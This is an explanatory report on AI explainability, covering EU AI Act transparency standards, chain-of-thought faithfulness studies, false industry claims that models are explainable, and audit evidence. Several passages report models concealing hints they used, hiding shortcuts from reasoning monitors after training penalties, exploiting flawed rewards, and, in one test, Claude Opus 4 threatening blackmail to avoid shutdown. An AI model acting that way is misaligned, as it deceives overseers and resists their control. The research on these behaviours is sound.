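"Sufficiently transparent" is hard to test without a standard. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for separate standards on record-keeping, on transparency and information for users, and on human oversight. European Parliament Research reports that the two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

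CEN approved ISO/IEC 12792, which lists things to disclose, as a European standard in August 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). A provider could use the list to draft its instructions for use. But European Parliament Research counted only one harmonised standard in October 2026, the one on quality management, so following ISO/IEC 12792 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 13.

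The standard written for that purpose is prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Its part numbers have changed, which makes older references unreliable. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) listed Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. In March, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a project entry from the Serbian standards institute, put transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave each subject its own part. A reference to "prEN 18229-2" therefore means accuracy and robustness in a document from early 2026, but transparency in a later one.

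| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft in November 2026, with no sign of a public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry in Germany ended on 7 October 2026 |

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. The transparency part, which matters most for Article 13, seems to be furthest behind. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on transparency as planned content, but the definitions are not public.

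A long sample of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is publicly available and includes the part on logging. It takes terms such as "provider" and "deployer" from the Act but doesn't define transparency, explainability or interpretability. It does define *traceability*, which recital 27 pairs with explainability, as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For the Act's record-keeping rules, this means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

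A bank could meet that definition by logging each application, the score, the decision and the network version. An inspector could then confirm that the approved network had given the harbour applicant 310 points. The log wouldn't show why the applicant got that score, so a system can be traceable without being explainable, and the recital is right to list the two separately.

The oversight part may come closer to covering reasons. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with subclauses on support for the people assigned to oversee a system and on their training material. The clause takes up only about a page of the draft. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which would go beyond the awareness of it that Article 14 requires.

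Little time remains to finish the transparency standard. The quality management standard failed its first vote, and ETUC counted 1,288 comments in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. That standard was cited in the Official Journal about nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the enquiry on the transparency standard would have to close by about March 2027 for it to be in place when the high-risk duties begin.

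If a draft standard is approved at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This would save months, but the first published version might keep an ambiguity that a commenter had pointed out in the definition of transparency. Article 13 will apply even if no standard is ready in time.

### What policy looked like in 2023

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed how governments handled explainability before most of these rules existed. They collected official communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the United States and the UK, dated 2018 or later. They identified common themes, such as transparency and trustworthiness, and compared the documents with research on algorithms, ethics and how people use explanations.

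Nannini and colleagues found that policies often relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. Governments mostly treated explanations as a tool for managing risk and paid little attention to whether anyone could produce them or whether the recipients could use them. Nannini and colleagues attributed this partly to researchers not agreeing on what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid. They worried that vague terms would give too much discretion to the organisations that supply explanations, which could claim to meet ethical principles without changing much. They made recommendations about how explanations should be defined, whether they are feasible and usable, and who should answer for them.

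They thought the GDPR leaned towards "an illusion of remedy" because it set no minimum for the type or sufficiency of an explanation. That criticism is much weaker now that the Court has set a minimum in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A person can now object that an explanation is unintelligible or doesn't describe what the company really did.

The AI Act was still a draft when they wrote. Article 13 of the draft required information for "users", a term that applicants could easily have thought included them. The final text replaced "users" with "deployers" and added the right to an explanation in Article 86, which the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

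Nannini and colleagues also reported that people who write AI standards had no agreed definition of explainability or interpretability. ISO and IEC have since published a definition of explainability, but the Act doesn't refer to it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions and a way to contest them. British courts don't have to follow the Court of Justice on how much information organisations must give.

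## Is a model's own account of its reasons an explanation?

A bank that used a large language model to decide on loans could ask it why it refused an applicant, and would get a fluent answer. The model produces that answer as it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another, and its training data contain many examples of people explaining credit refusals. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that led to the refusal.

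Reasons that a model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer, though it doesn't have to.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model influence one another, and found that the model worked on 36 + 59 in two ways at once.

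One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate what is in effect an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two paths and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

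The researchers asked the model how it got this answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced how it answered this version of the question, they found the same two paths as before.

Because attribution graphs are only approximate, the researchers also ran tests on the model itself. They found that it used the same table entry in a quite different task, completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so finding the right year again required adding 36 and 59, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature does what they think, since 9 and 9 make 18. The test covers only one feature in a model that is now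 old, but it provides causal evidence, unlike the model's own description of its method.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add separately, through whatever changes to its weights made its predictions of numbers more accurate. Nothing forced its explanation to match its method, so we don't need to suppose that it intended to deceive.

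### What the definitions make of that reply

The reply about carrying seems to count as an explanation under ISO/IEC TS 6254. An explanation there can be a justification, meaning information sufficient to reach a decision whether or not the system used it, and the school method does lead to 95. Under a literal reading, part of the reply might also count as a rationale, which is the stricter category, because one real cause is enough and the model did use the last digits. The reply would then qualify even though it describes a step that never happened.

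It fails under IEEE 7001, which excludes false information even when nobody means to mislead.

Researchers would ask whether the reply is faithful. For chains of thought, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions. A chain of thought is *sufficient* if it determines the answer, *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. The last condition is meant to catch rationalisation, where the text fits the answer but the model took the answer straight from the prompt. The reply about carrying can't meet this condition because the model gave it after answering.

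*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) lists two separate failures of *transparency*: stated reasoning that doesn't reflect the actual computation, and reasoning that nobody can follow. A system with both problems could arguably still be transparent in the ISO/IEC sense if its developer had told the right people about them.

A false account of how a model did a sum does little harm, but a false account of why a loan was refused puts the bank in the same position as when it blamed missed payments for a decision based on the harbour postcode. The difference is that a language model could write such a notice for every applicant at almost no cost.

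### Do models mention the hints they use?

A chain of thought may at least be necessary for reaching the answer. The Anthropic researchers traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, which asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's internal computation matched what it wrote. The other two involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it had no access to, and it was apparently guessing. In the other, the user had suggested an answer, and the model produced steps designed to lead to it. A reader who saw only the text would have had some trouble telling which calculation was genuine.

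Tracing an answer like this takes a lot of work, so researchers more often plant a hint and see whether the model mentions using it. Another Anthropic team did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and the answer hidden in a file's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this study and a similar one from 2023 as evidence that models frequently rely on hints without mentioning them.

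*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds hints that suggest a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint is very probably the cause. The questions are open-ended because a model choosing from four options would sometimes pick the hinted answer by luck. Suppose a model starts with 200 correct answers, switches to the hinted answer on 80 of them, and acknowledges the hint's influence on 20 of those 80. Its score is 20 / 80 = 25%. The other 120 questions don't count, so a model that rarely follows hints can get the same score as one that nearly always does.

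### Newer measurements

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, avoid this problem by also reporting how often a model follows a cue without mentioning it. They tested 15 openly available models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where people's values or expertise differ. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a cue about the user's preferences, such as being liberal or conservative.

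The cue was either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as the results of an email search. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material, such as the user's browsing history. The wording was identical in both places, so it can't explain a difference between them.

Gema and colleagues also set a higher standard for the reasoning. Most earlier tests asked only whether the model mentioned the cue. But a model could write that the user seems conservative, never mention it again, and give a thoroughly conservative answer. In this test, the chain of thought had to state an intention to tailor the answer. The rate of silent tailoring is then

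share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 20 of those 50 acknowledge it, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, meaning that 30 in every 100 answers follow the cue without acknowledging it.

All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference. Warning the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help, and changed the gap between tool and user by at most 7 points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because undisclosed tailoring to the user's own message increased.

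These findings are worrying for a bank that uses an AI agent, because the agent would get most of its information about an applicant from tools. Suppose it opens the applicant's file and finds an old email in which a branch manager complains about customers from the harbour district. Models were least likely to acknowledge this kind of cue, which is implicit and comes from a tool.

The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. A language model judged the transcripts, and when Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second one, it found more admissions for every model, though the main findings held. Some cases where a model seemed to follow the cue without admitting it may also be coincidences. The scenarios came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it about half the time, and the answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time.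 The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without a cue, but they couldn't rule it out. We also can't compare their rates with Anthropic's 25% and 39% to tell whether models have become more candid, because the tasks and the standard of admission are different.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch misbehaviour, but penalising the bad passages they find can make misbehaviour harder to catch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

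Penalising certain text rewards any change that removes it, whether the model takes fewer shortcuts or still takes them but writes about something else. At Google, a count of only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI had warned about this in 2025. Its researchers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reported that training a model to avoid thoughts of cheating in its chain of thought didn't eliminate the misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. They recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of leading models.

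It is evidently easy to train against a model's chain of thought by accident. Anthropic has done so more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood points out that developers might then see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it hadn't meant to. The habit of leaving intentions out of the reasoning could also spread, since developers may use one model's chains of thought to start training the next. But Redwood doesn't consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, and adds that the company's risk report doesn't depend much on being able to read the reasoning.

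Reasoning can become less informative even without such an accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses three tasks to compare control models with models that learned to exploit a flawed reward. In one task, the reward came from a judge that favoured any answer labelled as Gemini's, whatever its content. Training on flawed rewards could make it harder for another model to detect this exploitation from the chain of thought.

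The proposed remedy is to state the flaw in the reward explicitly. A language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and generates descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model to score well. Using this description improved detection by an average of 42 or 24 percentage points, depending on the measure, and made model outputs more likely to state the flaw being exploited. One output read, "We need to produce buggy solution." The method is promising because nobody has to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

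### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and any written account has to leave most of them out. An account that omits a hint may therefore still be accurate about what it includes.

They have three pieces of evidence. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, and for some models more than half did. When the researchers gave models more computation for reasoning, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Even when a model never mentioned the hint, the hint could change what the model wrote in its chain of thought, and the changed text then changed the answer.

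The last finding is important, but it supports a weaker conclusion than an applicant would want. Suppose the harbour postcode leads a language model to write a severe assessment of two missed payments, and that assessment leads it to refuse the loan. The written reasoning is necessary for the refusal, because a milder assessment would have produced an offer. But it leaves out the postcode, which matters to the applicant because someone with the same two missed payments and a different postcode would have got the milder assessment. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

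The case for treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation is stronger when the model can't do the task without writing. A network performs a limited number of steps for each token, so on a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. If a hint simply gives the answer, the model can easily use it without writing anything about it. If the hint were a long sum whose result pointed to the answer, the model would probably have to write out the sum, and a reader would see it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a proposal to treat the chain of thought as an external part of the computation, more like working on scrap paper than a message to the reader.

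A model's written reasoning can be hard to read, and some of it may play no part in producing the answer. The same paper reports a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader can't tell from the text when that happened, but an experimenter could cut the reasoning short at different points and see when the answer stops changing.

Most of this evidence supports the position Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They consider a chain of thought neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. They ask developers to test whether the reasoning is faithful enough for the decision at hand, and to report the results next to any interpretability claim based on that reasoning. This is compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's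 call to combine several kinds of test.

The argument from necessity helps a developer who monitors an agent through days of difficult programming more than it helps someone who has applied for a loan. A large model could probably turn income, debts and a postcode into a decision without writing anything down, so it need not write down the true reason. Judging by Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. Changing the postcode and running the loan application again still gives better evidence of the reason for the decision than asking the model.

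## What goes wrong when someone claims a model is explainable?

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden a letter objecting to his new executive order on AI. In response to concerns that nobody can follow a model's reasoning, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming any of them. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book about AI risk, quotes the sentence and lists some of the people who signed, including the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Meta.

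The firm made the same claim to two legislatures. In a statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Casado wrote that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). Only days earlier, Rudin and the AI executive Mike Capps had warned senators about black-box AI at the previous forum in the series, which was about transparency and explainability (WRAL TechWire, *AI safety is imperative*, 2023).

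Andreessen Horowitz sent the British version to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. The firm evidently reused its text, since *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* has the same passage about national security as Casado's statement, with the UK replacing America as the "technological beacon".

Researchers objected strongly. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Nanda thought almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. The most prominent result at the time was Anthropic's discovery, a month earlier, of understandable features in a language model with a single layer. More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,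 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, described many problems that were still unsolved.

Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the claim "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". If Anyone Builds It reports no known correction to either government by the firm or any signatory. Lovely adds that Casado still had the claim pinned on his Twitter page months after retracting it, and that he and the firm didn't respond to a request for comment. Both accounts come from the firm's critics, but Casado's Senate statement is public and contains the claim.

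Carmack's answer suggests how a false technical claim can reach a president. A signatory who mainly cares about regulation may skim the technical sentence, while the official who reads it sees a famous programmer's name underneath. The signatories could accurately have said that researchers had begun to find understandable features in very small models, but that would not have been a reason to drop a safety rule.

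### "Nobody understands these systems"

The claim that a model is not explainable is much easier to defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) collects similar statements from IBM and the *New York Times*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts large language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in the program meant and roughly how the program would behave if they changed one, but nobody can do this for a large language model.

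But people can also use this claim to avoid questions that have good answers. Suppose an applicant asks whether a bank's lending network takes postcodes into account, and the bank replies that nobody really understands neural networks. The bank chose the network's inputs, so it knows whether the postcode is one of them.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses the AI industry of cultivating this confusion. "Interpretability is not transparency," he writes. By transparency he means that companies share their training data, their criteria for assessing those data, any changes they make to users' text, and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A company can disclose these design decisions without understanding a single unit in the model's network. He also recalls that early campaigners against black boxes wanted to know things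 like what data a bank used to automate lending, and had little interest in the mathematics inside a network. He is right to separate interpretability from transparency, and his use of "transparency" is close to the ISO/IEC sense.

Salvaggio is less convincing when he says that we know how language models work because they associate words in a mathematical space. His main example is a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that the same engineer was having an affair. It threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because the prompt left the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept the shutdown, and the model continued the story it had been given.

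The prompt is worth disclosing because it helps readers understand the headlines, but it doesn't explain the result. Every run used the same scenario, and 16% of them ended without blackmail. The random choice of words can explain why runs differed, but not why the share with blackmail was 84% rather than 5%, or what change in training would have lowered it. We couldn't learn that from the complete training data either without a great many experiments.

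Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that even perfect measurements of a neural network don't amount to understanding it. He compares networks with markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed, and suspects that parts of any network will never have a rational explanation. Running some systems may be the only way to find out what they will do. He therefore expects laws that demand perfect explainability to age badly.

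That may be right about perfect explanations, but most people want a more limited one. The engineer who changed the applicant's postcode to one outside the harbour district needed only one extra run to find that the original postcode had lowered the score by 70 points. Nanda, despite objecting to the word "resolved", told Wiblin in an interview that neural networks are "only kind of a black box".

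### How people get from a true statement to a false one

Casado's sentence about the black box comes at the end of an argument for open-source AI. When code is public, he writes, thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" and quickly find the flaws. This fairly describes ordinary software and the fairly short program that runs an open language model. It doesn't describe the weights, which contain no lines written by a programmer for a reader to check. Access to the weights is still valuable, since Goodfire could study the units of a Qwen model only because its weights were public, but understanding a model also requires that kind of research.

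People make a similar mistake with documents. A mild case is the VDE guide that turned the AI Act's clear information into "clear explanations". A more dramatic case came in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and many commentators blamed a line in it that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line but later blamed other instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. It said it had identified them through ablations and other experiments. Commentators could find a plausible cause by reading the published prompt, but they couldn't confirm it that way.

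Another mistake is to generalise from one well-explained answer. In 2024, people noticed that many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The research lab Transluce looked at which activations were strongest in a small Llama model as it made this mistake. Some of them had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates or to Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 if you read the numbers as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

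This is good causal evidence about one answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the demonstration in If Anyone Builds It, applauded it, but he adds that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything about a single one. The demonstration doesn't show how the model compares numbers in general, and suppressing the same activations might even worsen its answers to questions about calendars. Similarly, the bank's engineer has explained why one applicant from the harbour district was 40 points short, but would have to test other refusals before saying anything about them.

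Researchers can also overstate their own results. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) criticised Anthropic for describing its work on sparse autoencoders in broad sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", when the paper mostly showed hand-picked examples. Before the paper came out, he had published ten predictions about what it would achieve, and by his own count it met the three easiest. For instance, Anthropic changed a model's behaviour by altering features, but it didn't choose the changes in advance or compare the method with established ways of making them. Casper thought this presentation had probably contributed to the Andreessen Horowitz claim.

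Several readers disagreed and blamed only the firm. One quoted Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had told the *New York Times* that "there are lots of other challenges ahead of us". Casper accepted that Olah's team was open about the remaining work, but thought researchers should write so that others can't easily misuse their sentences. The readers seem right about who was responsible, since no careful reader would take a result about one layer to mean "resolved". But Olah went on to say in the same sentence that what had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock", and a lobbyist could quote only that half.

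Sparse autoencoders carry another such risk. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* points out that when researchers allow fewer features to be active at once, the features seem more interpretable but are likely to be less trustworthy. An explanation that impresses an audience may therefore be less faithful to what the network does.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A company that understands all this can still mislead people by picking the explanation that suits it. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued this in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2023, which Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog. A bank that refuses a loan has little reason to reveal what would have changed its decision, since applicants might then make the smallest change that gets them accepted. LIME and SHAP can give very different explanations of the same refusal, and either explanation can change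 when the bank retrains its network slightly. The bank can choose among these explanations and still say it used a recognised method.

Von Luxburg thought there was more hope when the company and the user both want an accurate explanation, but there is still a mathematical problem. Standard SHAP gives each fact about an applicant one number, which works well if the effects of the facts simply add up, as in the scorecard. But if income matters only when debt is low, one number for income averages over quite different situations. An extended version of SHAP adds terms for pairs of facts, then for groups of three, and so on. For models that researchers can write as a sum of such terms, this version is faithful once it covers groups as large as the largest group of facts the model combines.

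With 20 facts about each applicant, standard SHAP gives 20 numbers. Adding a number for every pair of facts makes 20 + 190 = 210. A network may combine all 20 facts at once, and an explanation that covers every possible group of facts needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. The bank can guarantee that this explanation is complete, but it is too long for a person to read.

Hullman reports von Luxburg's conclusion that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation miss the point. That seems too pessimistic in the harbour applicant's case. A court could order the bank to run the application again with a different postcode, and the result wouldn't depend on anyone's choice between LIME and SHAP. The bank would still have an advantage because it knows which facts are worth changing.

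### Do explanations help people judge a model?

Professionals misread these tools as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP or with a simpler type of model that shows a graph for each input, and surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted faults in the data about people's incomes used in the observed sessions. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a strange spike in the graph at that age. One participant noticed the spike, couldn't explain it, and accepted it because the tool showed it. Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the tools' charts meant.

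Seeing inside a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but some saw the model's formula and others saw a black box. The model also displayed either two or eight facts about each apartment. Those who saw the formula with two facts were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong, for example about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

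Newer experiments use language models, which explain their answers in fluent paragraphs. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the answer was no more accurate.

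Explanations sometimes expose a bad model. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 students trusted the network. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, only 3 did. The fault was visible in the explanation, and the students already knew that snow doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf. A fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer doesn't show the reader a fault in this way.

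Some of this research may overstate how often people rely too much on a model. Hullman objects to studies that count every wrong answer a person accepts as overreliance. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 60% of applications correctly, the network judges 80% correctly, and the officer cannot tell which cases the network gets wrong. It is then sensible for the officer to follow the network every time, even though this means accepting 20 wrong answers in every 100. The bank should worry if an explanation makes officers follow the network more without helping them recognise those wrong answers.

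### Has anyone been penalised for such a claim?

There seems to be no well-known enforcement action over a claim that a model was explainable. The best-known cases about misleading AI claims involve other kinds of claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Later that year the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over its claims about how rarely its medical software made things up, and the Federal Trade Commission acted against IntelliVision for claiming that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias.

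A regulator can test those claims by looking at what a company runs or measuring its error rates. To test the claim "our model is explainable", the regulator would first have to establish what the company meant, and the company could choose the most generous definition after making the claim. But an American bank that gives a refused applicant false reasons breaks the law on credit refusals, whatever it has advertised about its model.

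### What would make the claim checkable?

A claim that a model is explainable can be proved wrong only if it specifies whose definition it uses, which system it covers, which behaviour is being explained, who the explanation is for, and what the evidence is. The table compares Andreessen Horowitz's claim with one the invented bank might make about its refusal notices.

| Part of the claim | Andreessen Horowitz | The bank |
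|---|---|---|
| Definition | Not specified | A rationale in TS 6254's sense, naming the fact that lowered the score most |
| System | AI models in general | Version 4 of the lending network, without the loan officers' decisions |
| Behaviour | All of their reasoning | Refusals of single applications |
| Audience | Not specified | Refused applicants |
| Evidence | Unnamed "recent advancements" | A test of 500 notices and a test with 100 applicants |

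For the first test, engineers could take 500 refused applications and replace the fact named in each notice with a typical value for people who got a loan. They would then replace each of the other facts in the same way, one at a time. A notice passes if replacing the fact it names raises the score more than replacing any other fact. The notice that cited two missed payments would fail. For the second test, the bank could show 100 applicants their notices and ask them to predict whether certain changed applications would succeed.

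Suppose 470 of the 500 notices pass, and 81 of the 100 applicants predict correctly. The bank can publish both figures, and an auditor with access to the network can repeat the first test. The bank should also publish the figures' limits. Changing one fact at a time can miss a refusal that depends on two facts together, and testing applicants doesn't measure what a loan officer would understand. IEEE 7001's drafters rejected the bare word "compliant" for a similar reason and asked for the level reached for each audience.

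The version number matters because the bank will retrain its network. Version 5 may weigh the same facts differently, so the bank can't make the same claim about it until someone reruns the tests.

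## Could evidence from inside a model satisfy an auditor or regulator?

An auditor can test the bank's refusal notices by changing inputs and comparing scores, without looking inside the network. The bank might also submit internal evidence, such as the patching experiment in which ten units restored 80% of a postcode's effect on the score. That is a respectable research result, but an auditor would need much more evidence before signing a report on the network.

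| What the auditor needs | What the experiment provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope | One pair of applications | The applicants, postcodes and network version that the finding covers |
| An error rate | A recovery of 80% | How often the method picks the wrong units or misses the right ones |
| Repeatability by outsiders | The engineer's own run | The same result from somebody with no stake in it, within a margin fixed beforehand |
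| Access | The engineer's copy of the network | The weights and activations of the version in use |
| A link to a requirement | "These units carry postcode information" | A rule that the network would break by using postcodes this way |

A finding may hold only for a limited time, because retraining can change what the ten units do. Barez and colleagues say regulators should have findings re-evaluated after a developer fine-tunes a model. They also say regulators should distinguish hypotheses generated by automated tools from validated findings.

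The error rate is the hardest item to supply. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the field has no accepted measures of whether mechanistic findings are faithful, complete or useful. Researchers can measure a method's errors only on networks whose workings they already know. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. A method that does well on those could still do badly on a large network whose circuits nobody designed.

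A deception detector with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. An auditor therefore also needs to know how common deception is in actual use.

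Evidence from inside a model can be sound and still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Only the evidence supplied with each passage varied. Some reports drew on notes about the passage, and others on internal evidence from a second model, such as feature labels. Reports with internal evidence cited more items on average than those with notes (10.1 against 3.9), but human reviewers rated them lower for grounding in the passage (3.25 against 4.52 out of 5).

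Yoo then supplied internal evidence from the wrong case. The reports still cited 9.7 items of it on average, and 39 of the 60 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The experiment shows that a report can cite a lot of internal evidence without depending on any of it. Such evidence could still be useful for auditing a model, since the auditor here was a small model and the answers were in the passage anyway.

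### Who checks the findings?

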